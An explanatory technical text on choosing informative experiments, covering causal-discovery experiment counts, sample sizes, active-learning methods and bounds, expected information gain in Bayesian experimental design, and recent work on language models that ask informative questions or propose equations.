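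To measure the direct effect, the grower can keep the number of weeds the same in every plot by pulling or planting them, and assign the fertiliser to plots at random. Comparing plots that merely happen to have equally many weeds can mislead. Suppose moist soil favours both weeds and tomatoes, and nobody has measured moisture. A fertilised plot with few weeds is probably dry. Comparing it with an unfertilised plot that has equally few weeds would make the fertiliser look less effective than it is.

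Holding all other variables fixed by hand quickly becomes impractical. For ten genes whose activity can be high, medium or low, Eberhardt and colleagues calculate that testing each of the 45 pairs at every combination of the other eight genes' values would take at least 295,245 experiments in the worst case. They show that holding variables fixed by hand is never necessary if there are no hidden causes, because statistical comparison within the data from the N − 1 experiments can replace it.

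When variables have hidden common causes, setting one variable at a time may never be enough to find all the direct effects among them. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured in 2005 that N such experiments would still suffice for N variables, but a later paper by Eberhardt contains a counterexample. In it, x affects y and y affects z, while one hidden factor affects both x and z and another affects both y and z. Experiments that set only one variable cannot show whether x also affects z directly, but an experiment that sets both x and y can. N experiments that each set all variables but one are enough to find the direct effects among N variables. For 16 variables, that means 16 experiments that each set 15 variables.

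If all effects are linear, meaning that a change in a cause always produces a proportional change in its effect, simpler experiments suffice. The grower can measure how many weeds the fertiliser adds and, separately, how much each weed reduces yield. The effect through weeds is 20 × (−0.2) = −4 kg. Subtracting this from the total effect of 2 kg gives a direct effect of 6 kg.

Some questions can't be settled by any experiment. Suppose 50% of patients recover with a drug and 50% recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may reverse every patient's outcome, curing those who would have stayed ill and preventing the others from recovering. In either case, a trial would show 50% recovery in both groups, however many patients took part. Emadi uses models of this form to show that even knowing everything that interventions do to groups is not always enough to determine what would have happened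 to an individual.

### How large each experiment has to be

Eberhardt and colleagues describe their bounds as combinatorial, not statistical. They count each arrangement of set and free variables as one experiment and assume it shows exactly which variables respond. In practice, the experimenter has to repeat each arrangement many times to distinguish a response from noise.

The number of repetitions follows from the standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate. If yields vary between similar plots with a variance of σ², the difference between the averages of two groups of n plots has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). To detect an effect of size d reliably, this error has to be a sufficiently small fraction of d. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm, d must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

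**n ≈ 16 σ² / d²** plots per group.

With a standard deviation of 4 kg, the grower needs about 64 plots per group to detect the total effect of 2 kg. Detecting an effect of 1 kg would require about 256, because halving the effect quadruples the number of plots needed. The direct effect of 6 kg would need only about 7 plots per group, but the grower would have to control the weeds in all of them. Halving the standard deviation, for example by using more uniform soil, would reduce the required sample to a quarter.

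Finding the links among many variables can take far more data. To check whether two of 16 yes/no variables have a direct link, an analyst may have to compare cases that match on the other 14. Those 14 variables have 16,384 possible combinations of values, so even a large data set may contain few cases of each. Five experiments can therefore require many thousands of measurements.

### When observation is enough

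Observation can identify causes when the observer knows something about the system that the records do not show. In a natural experiment, an outside event sets the variable by chance. If a power cut stopped the filters in some fish tanks, the farmer could compare the leftovers in those tanks with the leftovers in the others. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) places data of this kind between observation and intervention, because something has changed the system but the observer did not choose the change. The comparison works only if the power cut was unrelated to other causes of leftovers and affected leftovers only through cloudiness. If the filters failed in the warmest tanks, warmth could again explain the difference.

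Knowing the order of events also helps, since a cause cannot come after its effect. If the water always turns cloudy before any food is left over, the farmer can rule out rotting food as the cause, but not warmth. Mooij and colleagues note that researchers in epidemiology and economics often know which way an effect would have to run, but not whether a hidden factor is responsible. If there are no hidden causes and no cancellations, the order of all the variables is enough, because the records show which pairs have a direct link and the order gives the direction of each link. For the 16 fully linked variables, the order supplies all 44 missing bits.

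The shape of the noise can also reveal the direction of causation. Eberhardt reports that, in 2006, Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed that observation identifies the whole causal graph if all effects are linear, there are no hidden causes and the noise is non-Gaussian (it does not follow a bell curve). Suppose X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y equals X plus noise that is also +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of X. Subtracting X from Y leaves the noise, which has the same distribution whatever X is. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of X is Y/2. Its error is zero when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. Since the error depends on Y, an analyst can conclude that Y is not the cause. If X and the noise both followed bell curves, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, so it would not show which variable was the cause.

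Methods of this kind are not very reliable on real data. Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables whose causal direction is known, such as the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. One of the best methods they tested looks for a similar asymmetry but also allows curved relationships. It chose the right direction for 63% of the pairs (± 10 percentage points), compared with 50% for guessing. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, an answer that is right 63% of the time provides about 0.05 bits of information. A large enough experiment that sets one of the two variables would provide the full bit needed to determine the direction.

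## Active learning: choosing which case to test next

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which case to test next. In the standard set-up, it has a large pool of cases and can request the label of any of them. A chemist, for example, may have descriptions of a million molecules and need a laboratory test to find out a molecule's label, which is whether it binds to a given protein. The goal is to learn a classifier, a rule that predicts the label of every case, from as few labels as possible. A passive learner gets the labels of cases picked at random.

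Each candidate classifier is a hypothesis, and each request for a case's label is an experiment. A classifier's error is the share of all cases it labels wrongly.

### Random and chosen labels on a threshold

A factory wants to predict which of its glued joints will hold. Joints that cured above some critical temperature hold and the others break, but nobody knows that temperature, and testing a joint destroys it. The factory has recorded each joint's curing temperature and wants a cut-off that misclassifies at most 0.1% of joints.

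If the factory tests joints at random, it learns that the cut-off lies between the hottest joint that broke and the coolest that held. After n tests, about 2/n of all joints fall in that gap on average, so an error of 0.1% takes on the order of 1,000 tests. The factory could instead line up 1,000 untested joints by temperature and test the one in the middle. If it holds, the cut-off is in the cooler half, and if it breaks, in the warmer half. The factory can then test the middle joint of that half and keep halving, and ten tests are enough to find the cut-off. Dasgupta, a computer scientist at UC San Diego, points out in the survey *Two faces of active learning* that halving needs about 20 labels (here, test results) where random selection needs a million.

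Random tests do badly here because most of their results are predictable. Once the gap has shrunk to 1% of joints, 99 out of 100 random tests fall outside it, where existing results already predict the outcome. The average random test then yields less than 0.01 bits, while a test in the middle of the gap still yields a full bit.

### Four ways to choose

The version space is the set of hypotheses that fit every label so far. For the glued joints, that means all the cut-offs inside the gap.

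David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner devised a simple active learning method, which Dasgupta calls CAL after their initials. The learner looks at cases one at a time. If every hypothesis in the version space predicts the same label, the learner records that label without requesting it. If they disagree, it requests the label and drops the hypotheses that got it wrong. To check for disagreement without listing every hypothesis, the learner can try to fit a classifier to the known labels plus a positive label for the new case, then try again with a negative label. If both attempts succeed, the hypotheses disagree.

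CAL requests every informative label, even one that can exclude only a tiny part of the version space. Generalized binary search compares all the cases in the pool and requests the label that splits the version space most evenly, weighting each hypothesis by its probability. Suppose four hypotheses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A case that separates the first hypothesis from the other three splits the probability 0.4 to 0.6, and a case that separates the first two from the last two splits it 0.7 to 0.3, so the learner requests the label for the first case.

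With a neural network, nobody can list or weigh all the hypotheses that fit the data. Query by committee instead draws two hypotheses at random from the version space and requests the label if they disagree. They disagree half the time on a case that splits the version space evenly, but only 2% of the time on a case that splits it 99 to 1, so most of the labels requested are for informative cases.

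Uncertainty sampling is simpler still, and *LLM on a Budget* (2025) describes it as the most commonly used strategy. The learner fits a single model and requests the label of the case the model is least sure about. With four possible labels, the ideal case is one where the model gives each label a probability of 25%.

### Why greedy choice comes close to the best plan

Generalized binary search is greedy: it chooses the best next label without looking further ahead. A better plan might accept an uneven split now to allow very even splits later. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, describes a problem with 2n + 1 hypotheses of very unequal probability. The best plan needs fewer than three labels on average, while the greedy rule needs at least n/2, which is ten labels for 41 hypotheses.

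He also proved that the greedy rule needs, on average, at most 4 ln(1/p) times as many labels as the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, that factor is about 28.

The idea behind the proof is that if the best plan needs Q labels on average, at least one available label must exclude, on average, roughly 1/Q of the probability. The greedy rule picks a label at least as good. If this held at every step, each label would multiply the probability left on false hypotheses by about 1 − 1/Q, and after roughly Q × ln(1/p) labels, less than the probability of a single hypothesis would remain. The full proof is harder because the remaining hypotheses may be ones that even the best plan is slow to tell apart. In the glued-joint example, an even split is available at every step, so the greedy rule matches the best plan and the factor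 of 28 doesn't matter.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified the general property that makes greedy choice work. A problem is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of an action never grows as more results come in. Excluding equally probable hypotheses has this property because each hypothesis can be excluded only once. If a learner can request k labels, the greedy rule excludes on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the probability that the best plan with k labels would exclude. With 2k labels, it excludes on average at least 86% of what that same k-label plan would.

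The guarantee does not cover actions that are useful only in combination. Golovin and Krause give the example of a treasure hunt in which several clues jointly encode the location, so no single clue seems worth getting. The guarantee on how many actions the greedy rule needs to finish a task has also been revised. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) reports that Golovin and Krause first claimed a factor that grows logarithmically, then replaced it with its square. Other researchers have since proved a bound of four times the original factor.

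### Where choosing gains little

These guarantees compare the greedy rule with the best plan, but the best plan can be slow too. Suppose that joints also fail in one of 1,000 narrow humidity bands, each containing 0.1% of joints. A joint that holds rules out only its own band, just as a failed attempt on the padlock excluded only one combination. Dasgupta shows in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that when the positive cases may lie in any one of 1/ε separate regions, each with probability ε, a learner must test about half of the regions to have even a 50% chance of finding the right one, which here means about 500 tests.

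The same difficulty arises with a classifier as simple as a straight line. Dasgupta places the cases on a circle, and the line separates the positive cases from the negative ones. The learner can label random cases until it finds at least one of each kind, then use repeated halving to find the two points where the line crosses the circle. If the smaller side contains a quarter of the cases, the first stage takes four or five labels and the second takes about 20 to reach an error of 0.1%. If the smaller side contains only 0.1% of the cases, the first stage takes about 1,000 labels, which is no better than random selection.

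The number of labels needed, averaged over all the ways a line can divide the pool, grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size. But this isn't true of every problem. Dasgupta proves that if a learner knows only that exactly ten joints in a pool of 1,000 are defective, any plan needs at least 125 labels on average.

Adding other cases to the pool can make better experiments available, as the extra genuine coin did in the weighing puzzle. In Dasgupta's three-dimensional version of the circle example, the classifiers are planes through a fixed point, and the pool also includes a few cases of a second kind. A plane that cuts off only a sliver of the ordinary cases still divides the second kind exactly in half. The learner can therefore find the plane's direction by a binary search over the second kind, which shows where on the original circle to look for the sliver. The number of labels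 needed falls from about 1/ε to a multiple of log(1/ε), though the learner may have to collect an enormous number of unlabelled cases to get enough of the second kind.

In such examples, many of the tests are used to prove the answer rather than to find it. If the factory has no bad humidity band, a learner that assumes so is right from the start, and 1,000 tests only confirm it. If there is a band and it contains a share s of the joints, finding it takes about 1/s tests, however precisely the learner must then locate its edges. After that, each halving of the error takes only about two more tests, so active learning needs fewer tests than passive learning if the required error is small enough. *Activized Learning* (2011) develops general methods for turning passive learners into active ones that need fewer labels, but also notes that for many problems active learning does no better than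 passive learning in the worst case.

### The disagreement coefficient

In 2007 Steve Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient, which measures how many tests a method like CAL can save. The calculation starts with all the hypotheses that differ from the true one on at most a share r of cases. The share of cases on which at least two of these hypotheses disagree is then divided by r. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio takes for any r.

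For the curing temperature, the cut-offs within r of the true one disagree only about joints within r of it on either side. The ratio is 2r/r, so the coefficient is 2. The coefficient is much larger for the humidity band if the band can start and end anywhere. When the true band contains 0.1% of joints, a very narrow band elsewhere differs from it on barely more than 0.1% of them. Such narrow bands can lie at any humidity, so some of them disagree about any given joint, and the coefficient is about 1,000 or more.

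Without noise, CAL needs roughly θ × d × log(1/ε) labels to reach an error rate of ε, according to Dasgupta. Here θ is the disagreement coefficient and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. A passive learner, which learns from randomly chosen cases, needs about d/ε labels. If the cases are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions and the boundary is flat and passes through the sphere's centre, d is 100 and θ is at most 10. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an error rate of 0.1% then takes about 10,000 chosen labels or 100,000 random ones.

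### What noise costs

So far, some hypothesis has fitted every label. When labels are noisy, even the best classifier has some error ν, and the learner tries to get within ε of it. Dasgupta reports that for any family of hypotheses there are situations in which every active learner needs at least about

**d × ν² / ε²** labels.

The corresponding bound for a passive learner is d × ν/ε². If the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the learner must come within one percentage point of it, the bound is 100d for an active learner and 1,000d for a passive one. Getting within a tenth of a point would make both bounds 100 times larger, so choosing which cases to label still saves a factor of ten but no longer gives an exponential advantage.

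A rough calculation gives the same formula. Suppose about 10% of cases fall in a region where labels are almost coin tosses. To improve its overall error by one percentage point, the learner has to detect a bias of about 0.1 in those tosses. As with the fertilised plots, the number of measurements needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so this takes about (1/0.1)² = 100 labels. An active learner can request all of them from the noisy region, but a passive learner gets only one label in ten from there, so it needs about 1,000.

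Noise near the boundary does the most harm, because an active learner ends up requesting most of its labels there. Dasgupta also ran a simulation with ten-dimensional cases in which the best flat boundary had an error of 5%. Choosing labels brought no advantage until the error fell to about 8%. After that the advantage grew quickly, and 50 chosen labels gave the same accuracy as about 500 random ones. He gave the algorithm an ideal setting that a real learner could not use, because it depends on knowing the best classifier's errors.

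### Bias in the chosen sample

A learner that relies on one model can permanently miss part of the data. Dasgupta gives an example in which the cases form four groups along a line, with 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the total. Suppose the cases are joints, ordered from coolest to hottest. All the joints in the first group break, and all those in the second hold. In the third group, the cooler half break and the warmer half hold. All the joints in the fourth group hold. The best single cut-off lies between the first and second groups and misclassifies 2.5% of the joints.

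A small random sample probably contains only joints from the two large groups, so the first model's cut-off falls near the middle, in the third group. Uncertainty sampling then tests joints close to the cut-off, so every joint it tests is also in the third group. The learner never tests the second group and keeps predicting with high confidence that every joint there breaks. It settles on a cut-off with an error of 5%, however many more joints it tests.

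CAL was not designed for noisy labels, but a later method extends it by keeping all the hypotheses whose error on the labels so far is close to the lowest. At first these include every cut-off between the two large groups, so the second group still gets tested. Another method sorts the cases into clusters without labels, then requests labels for randomly chosen cases in each cluster and splits the clusters whose labels turn out to be mixed. Dasgupta tried this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. One division into 50 clusters would mislabel only 12% of the images if every image were given the most common digit in its cluster.

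Selection also distorts measurements of a model's performance. If an evaluator picks the questions that seem hardest, the model's error rate will be higher on them than overall, so the evaluator has to weight the results to compensate. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used such weights, and chose the test questions with models that need little compute. The estimates were generally more accurate than those from randomly chosen questions, but they were poor for one 70-billion-parameter model on SST-2, a standard sentiment test.

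### Evidence from pretrained models

A model that has already learned from large amounts of text or images starts with a strong prior, so choosing carefully which cases to label may help it less. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this for preference training, in which a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge says which of two is better, and training makes the preferred answer more probable. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and prompts on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. They compared random pairs of answers with pairs chosen by a rule, using the same labelling budget for both. The rule picks the prompts on which the model's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs of answers whose implied scores differ most.

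Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. With one 1.7-billion-parameter model, it did no better under any of three judges, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The main exception was Gemma-2B. Training collapsed in some runs with random selection, which lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another. With active selection, the score changed by less than half a point.

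Oh and colleagues attribute the null result to the models' strong priors and to the variety already in their answers. But the second step of their rule favours pairs that the model already ranks confidently, so the experiment is weaker evidence against rules that choose the most uncertain comparisons. They also tested only this rule and did not test any model near the frontier.

Uncertainty sampling itself did slightly better in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok. The study compared four selection strategies with random selection, using labels from people and from language models. All four came within 0.04 of random selection on a score that averages performance over the labelling budget, and none was reliably better. Uncertainty sampling beat random selection in 11 of 12 comparisons, but by small margins. The price of labels mattered more than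 how cases were selected. Having a language model label 25,000 comments cost about a tenth as much as the study's smaller set of human labels, and gave the best results for three of the four classifiers tested.

Other studies report larger gains. *LLM on a Budget* had a large language model label texts for smaller classifiers and found that its selection method needed up to 80% fewer labels than random selection. Four of its five classifiers were conventional models without pretraining, such as random forests. *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025) searched for good options in software-engineering tables with up to tens of thousands of rows. Most of the improvement came within the first 30 labels, and random selection was never the method that most often ranked first. Pretraining does not always remove the benefit. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed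 for Active Learning?* (2026) reports consistent improvements for a vision model on an image-recognition task, whether it was pretrained or trained from scratch.

Krause and Chang (2025) make a far bigger claim in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, which covers a system that detects unsafe advertisements at Google. As the title suggests, their method combines selection with better labels, so the reduction cannot be credited to selection alone.

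Materials science offers a test closer to a novel domain. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them, and each label for training one can require a computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculation. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reviews whether large pretrained potentials have made targeted selection unnecessary. Only 2.8–5% of the models met the accuracy benchmark for the energy needed to form a crystal defect, and only 1–13% met those for elastic constants. In some cases, though, a model's training on other chemical elements could replace active learning on the material being studied.

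## Bayesian experimental design: ranking experiments by expected information

An active learner usually picks from a pool of ready-made cases. In a laboratory, an experimenter can often choose a temperature, dose or waiting time from a continuous range, and the result is noisy. In Bayesian experimental design, the experimenter uses a model of the experiment to predict how much information each option would yield, and chooses the option with the highest prediction. The statistician Dennis Lindley pioneered the approach in 1956, according to *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021).

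### Expected information gain

Lindley's measure, the expected information gain (EIG), is the entropy before an experiment minus the average entropy after it:

**EIG = H(prior) − Σ p(y) × H(posterior after y)**

The sum runs over the possible outcomes y, and p(y) is the probability the learner gives each one before running the experiment.

A boiler keeps shutting down. An engineer thinks the cause is a faulty sensor (probability 0.5), a worn pump (0.25), a blocked filter (0.125) or a leaking valve (0.125), which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits. Inspecting the sensor shows for certain whether it is at fault. If it is, the entropy falls to zero. If it isn't, the other three faults have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Each result has a 50% chance, so the average entropy after the inspection is 0.75 bits. The expected information gain (EIG) is the reduction from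 1.75 bits to 0.75 bits, which is 1 bit. Inspecting the filter has only a one-in-eight chance of finding the fault, and its EIG is 0.54 bits.

The same quantity is also the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome, which the learner can calculate from the other side:

**EIG = H(outcome) − Σ p(h) × H(outcome if h is true)**

This is the uncertainty about the result, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the right hypothesis h. The sensor inspection has a 50/50 result that depends only on the fault, so it scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The vapour test on the battery pack scores 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 bits, as before. An experiment with an unpredictable result therefore scores zero if the result would be just as unpredictable to someone who already knew h.

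### Information per unit of cost

Suppose the sensor inspection takes three hours and the filter inspection takes one. The sensor inspection then yields 0.33 bits per hour and the filter inspection 0.54, so the filter inspection now ranks first. When experiments differ in length, bits per hour replaces r × b in the limit on learning time.

Choosing the highest ratio at each step does not always give the fastest plan. Suppose the engineer can also inspect the pump, which takes three hours, but can't reach the valve. Under the ratio rule, the engineer checks the filter first, then the sensor, then the pump, and takes 4.75 hours on average to identify the fault. Checking the sensor first, then the filter and the pump, takes 4.63 hours on average, because half the time the engineer doesn't have to open the filter.

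A larger error can arise when tests are noisy and the learner has to repeat them. Suppose a doctor is fairly sure of a diagnosis but must rule out two other diseases. A £10 blood test gives evidence against only the first, and a £100 scan gives equally strong evidence against only the second. The doctor needs equal numbers of the two tests, at £110 a pair. A doctor who instead divides each test's evidence by its price and then balances the two totals will order ten scans for every blood test. That costs £1,010 and gives no more evidence against the first disease than the £110 pair.

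Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs*, call this the "bit-per-buck" heuristic. They show that a learner should instead maximize the average evidence per test divided by the average cost per test. They simulated three versions of Chernoff's confirmation rule with 32 hypotheses and 16 tests that cost between 1 and 150. Depending on the error rate allowed, the average total cost was up to about 4,700 with bit-per-buck, 855 with the original rule, which ignores costs, and 415 with the corrected rule.

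### From a model to the next experiment

In one of Foster and colleagues' test problems, a psychologist wants to know how much less a participant values money that arrives later, and can ask 20 questions of the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?"

The psychologist starts with a model, commonly one that values £100 in D days at 100 / (1 + kD) pounds, where k is larger for less patient people. The prior is a distribution over k, and the model also gives the probability that a participant with a given k takes the immediate payment. Each candidate design is an offer of £R today or £100 in D days. For each pair of R and D, software draws many values of k from the prior and simulates the answers. If the offer is £20 today or £100 in 100 days, nearly every simulated participant waits, so the answer would reveal almost nothing about k. If the immediate payment is £70, a participant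 with k = 0.001 values the later payment at £91 and waits, while one with k = 0.01 values it at £50 and takes the cash, so the answer helps distinguish the two values of k. The software chooses the pair with the highest expected information gain (EIG), the participant answers, and Bayes' rule updates the distribution over k, which becomes the prior for the next question.

The calculation can be very slow because it contains an average inside an average. To score one simulated result, the software compares the result's probability under the k that produced it with its average probability over all values of k. With yes/no answers, two such averages cover every case, but with continuous measurements, each simulated result is different and needs its own inner average. *Multilevel Double Loop Monte Carlo and Stochastic Collocation Methods with Importance Sampling* (2018) tries to speed up the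 standard method, which uses one loop of random samples inside another. With 1,000 samples in each loop, the standard method evaluates the model a million times to score one design and a billion times to compare 1,000 designs. The software has to repeat the calculation after every real result because the posterior has changed.

Cutting the inner loop short makes experiments look more informative than they are, because the method takes the logarithm of the inner average, and the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (2020) corrects this bias by randomly varying the size of the inner loop.

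### Training a policy in advance

Foster and colleagues avoid the calculation during the experiment by training a neural network beforehand. Their method, Deep Adaptive Design, trains the network to take in all the designs and results so far and output the next design. Each training run starts by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and treating it as true. The network picks a design, the model simulates a result, and this repeats until the budget of experiments runs out. The score is high if the full set of results is much more probable under the true hypothesis than under a batch of others drawn from the prior. On average, this score is a lower bound on the total information gained, and the bound tightens as the batch grows. Training adjusts the network to raise the score, which doesn't require computing a posterior.

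In a test with two hidden signal sources and 30 measurements, the network learned to search in a spiral until it detected a strong signal, then measure repeatedly nearby. It gained at least a fifth more information than a fixed plan, random choice or a step-by-step calculation. It chose all 30 measurements in 0.05 seconds, while the step-by-step method took 8,963 seconds (about two and a half hours). On the money questions, it needed 0.09 seconds for 20 questions, compared with 25 seconds for a specialized step-by-step method, and again gained more information.

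These results come from simulations in which the model was exactly right, and the times don't include training. Training in advance makes most sense when a laboratory will run the same kind of experiment many times, such as a survey with thousands of participants. If each experiment takes a week, a calculation of two and a half hours adds little delay.

### Looking only one step ahead

Like generalized binary search, the step-by-step procedure is greedy. Foster and colleagues give a simple example of how this fails. The task is to cut a line twice so that the three pieces are as equal as possible. The best single cut is in the middle, but then no second cut can give three equal pieces. The right cuts are at one third and two thirds.

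A rule that looks only one step ahead sometimes has no basis for choosing a first experiment. Suppose a detector has a 50% chance of having its wires swapped, which reverses every reading. Measuring an unknown sample then yields no information about the sample, and neither does checking the detector on a known one. The rule therefore scores each experiment at zero, even though doing both yields a full bit.

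The remedy is to score whole sequences of experiments. Searching every sequence is rarely possible, since 100 designs with two outcomes each give 200 branches at every step and 8 million after three. Deep Adaptive Design avoids this search by training a network on a score that includes the information from the entire sequence. A design that gains little now can therefore score well if it makes later ones more informative. Foster and colleagues suggest this is one reason their network beat methods that did far more computing during the experiment. The other reason they give is that those methods had to approximate the posterior at each step, and a poor approximation leads to poor designs.

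### Models that leave out the truth

EIG measures how much we would expect to learn from an experiment if the model were right, so when the model is wrong, the experiments that would expose the error can score low. A pharmacologist who assumes that a drug's effect changes in a straight line with the dose will learn most about the slope by testing only the lowest and highest doses. If the effect actually rises and then falls, those two doses may have the same effect, and the pharmacologist will conclude that the drug does nothing. Measurements at middle doses would reveal the curve, but they have a lower EIG under the straight-line model.

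One response is to choose experiments that would still be informative if the model were somewhat wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) maximizes the information gained in the worst case, allowing the true probabilities to differ from the assumed ones by up to a set limit. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the usual likelihood with a loss function that can be less sensitive to errors in the model. This method performed about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong.

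*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) instead scores experiments by how well they could detect that the model is wrong. In the drug example, such a score would favour the middle doses. Research on this problem is fairly recent. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, notes that statisticians have studied how wrong inputs affect Bayesian conclusions for decades, but have studied how they affect the choice of experiments much less.

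Two of the systems below use a language model to propose better models.

### Bits that do not change the decision

EIG gives every bit of information about the hypotheses equal weight, whether or not it matters to the person paying for the experiment. Suppose the boiler engineer must order one of two repair kits tonight and has time for only one inspection first. One kit repairs the sensor or the pump, and the other repairs the filter or the valve. Without any inspection, the first kit has a 75% chance of being the right one.

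Inspecting the sensor yields 1 bit but cannot improve the engineer's choice of kit. If the sensor is faulty, the engineer orders the first kit, as planned. If it is fine, the two kits are equally likely to be right, so the engineer may as well still order the first. Inspecting the filter yields only 0.54 bits, but if the filter is blocked, the engineer switches to the second kit. Inspecting the filter therefore raises the overall chance of ordering the right kit to 87.5%.

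A partial remedy is to count only the information about the quantities that matter, as *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) does. In the boiler example, the sensor inspection yields 0.31 bits about which kit is needed and the filter inspection 0.29, so even the focused measure ranks the useless inspection slightly higher. To get the right answer, the engineer has to calculate the value of information, which is how much better the decision is expected to turn out with the result than without it. That requires stating in advance what the decision is and how bad each mistake would be, which is often impossible in basic research.

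### Language models that calculate which question to ask

Classical Bayesian design needs someone to write down the hypotheses and a probability for every result. A language model can supply both in ordinary words, so the method can be used on problems that nobody has formalized. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) tried this on Twenty Questions, a game in which one player asks yes/no questions to identify something the other has in mind.

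At each turn, the language model lists candidates, such as names of celebrities, and the program discards those that contradict earlier replies. The model then proposes a varied set of questions and estimates the probability of a "yes" for each remaining candidate. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's EIG and asks the question with the highest EIG. In an illustrative example, asking whether the person is European has an EIG of 0.80 bits, while asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an EIG of 0.01 bits. The replies are almost equally hard to predict (0.97 and 0.89 bits of uncertainty, respectively), but knowing who the person is would barely help to predict the reply about metal.

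Choudhury and colleagues tested six models, all released in 2024, on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. A second language model answered the questions. On average, the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model to ask good questions. GPT-4o identified 45% of the animals with prompting alone, 62% when it also reasoned in writing before each question, and 93% with the full method. A simpler method, which chose the question that split the candidates most evenly, reached 83%. Gains were smallest on things, where one model with 8 billion parameters went from 10% to 26%.

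They also removed parts of the method one at a time. GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25% when the program stopped discarding candidates that contradicted earlier replies, and to 70% when the program used the question GPT-4o picked as most informative instead of the one with the highest EIG. So GPT-4o had enough knowledge of animals to play well, but it was poor at keeping track of what the replies had ruled out, and it picked worse questions than the EIG calculation did.

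Twenty yes/no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the game leaves room for many inefficient questions. It is also much easier than research because the model has read about nearly every possible answer.

### Training models to ask informative questions

BED-LLM repeats its sampling and calculation at every turn, which takes a lot of computation. Two papers from 2026 present methods that instead train the model in advance to choose informative questions, much as Deep Adaptive Design trains a network.

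In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to play Twenty Questions. The reward combined a question's expected information gain (EIG) with a bonus for identifying the target on that turn or within the next two. They considered both parts necessary because a model also has to recognize when it knows enough to guess. In early trials, the model rarely made specific guesses, so they first trained it on the bonus alone.

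Training more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters. During play, the trained models used less than a twenty-fifth as much computing as BED-LLM and beat it in two of four comparisons. A model with 14 billion parameters improved much less, by 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. On that model, BED-LLM did better than plain prompting on plants but worse on animals, so its large gains in the original study do not carry over to every model. The trained 7-billion-parameter model also asked better questions on MediQ, a medical diagnosis test it was not trained on.

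Hartmann and colleagues calculated the EIG from the trained model's own beliefs, which may be wrong. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) instead used a fixed list of hypotheses and had a larger language model estimate the probability of each answer. They also rewarded the written reasoning that led to a question. The resulting models gathered more information than both kinds of earlier method, with much less computation, and the skill again transferred to medical dialogues.

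The expected information gain was a better reward than the gain a question actually produced. When 64 animals are equally likely, asking "is it a penguin?" yields 6 bits if the answer is yes, but the expected gain is only 0.12 bits. A model rewarded for actual gains will therefore sometimes receive a large reward for a bad question. Kriz and colleagues also found that adding up the expected gains over several turns could help in problems where a one-step rule fails.

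### Proposing models and testing them

The model can name the right answer in Twenty Questions, but in science the right equation may not be among the candidates anyone has listed. In two 2026 systems that address this problem, a language model proposes equations, and conventional statistical software fits them to the data, calculates their probabilities and chooses the next experiment.

In Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the agent checks how well the current best equation predicts the data. If the error is too large, it prompts a language model for new equations, giving it the existing ones and, where possible, showing where they went wrong. It then runs the experiment for which the surviving equations' predictions differ most, using that difference to approximate the EIG. One benchmark, ChemBench, contains 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The agent controls seven conditions, such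 as temperature and acidity, and has to work out an equation for the reaction rate.

Murphy reports that the agent needs fewer experiments than the baselines to reach a given accuracy. The results are more mixed in three examples, each after 15 experiments. The agent recovered the standard equation for a simple enzyme with an error of 0.002, against 0.011 for a rival system, LLM-AutoSciLab. For a reaction with an inhibitor and a temperature effect, the agent's equation had three unnecessary factors but still met the benchmark's error threshold of 0.05, with an error of 0.033 against the rival's 0.750. In the third example, the agent wrongly proposed a rate that levels off at high concentrations and failed with an error of 0.115, while the rival passed with 0.018.

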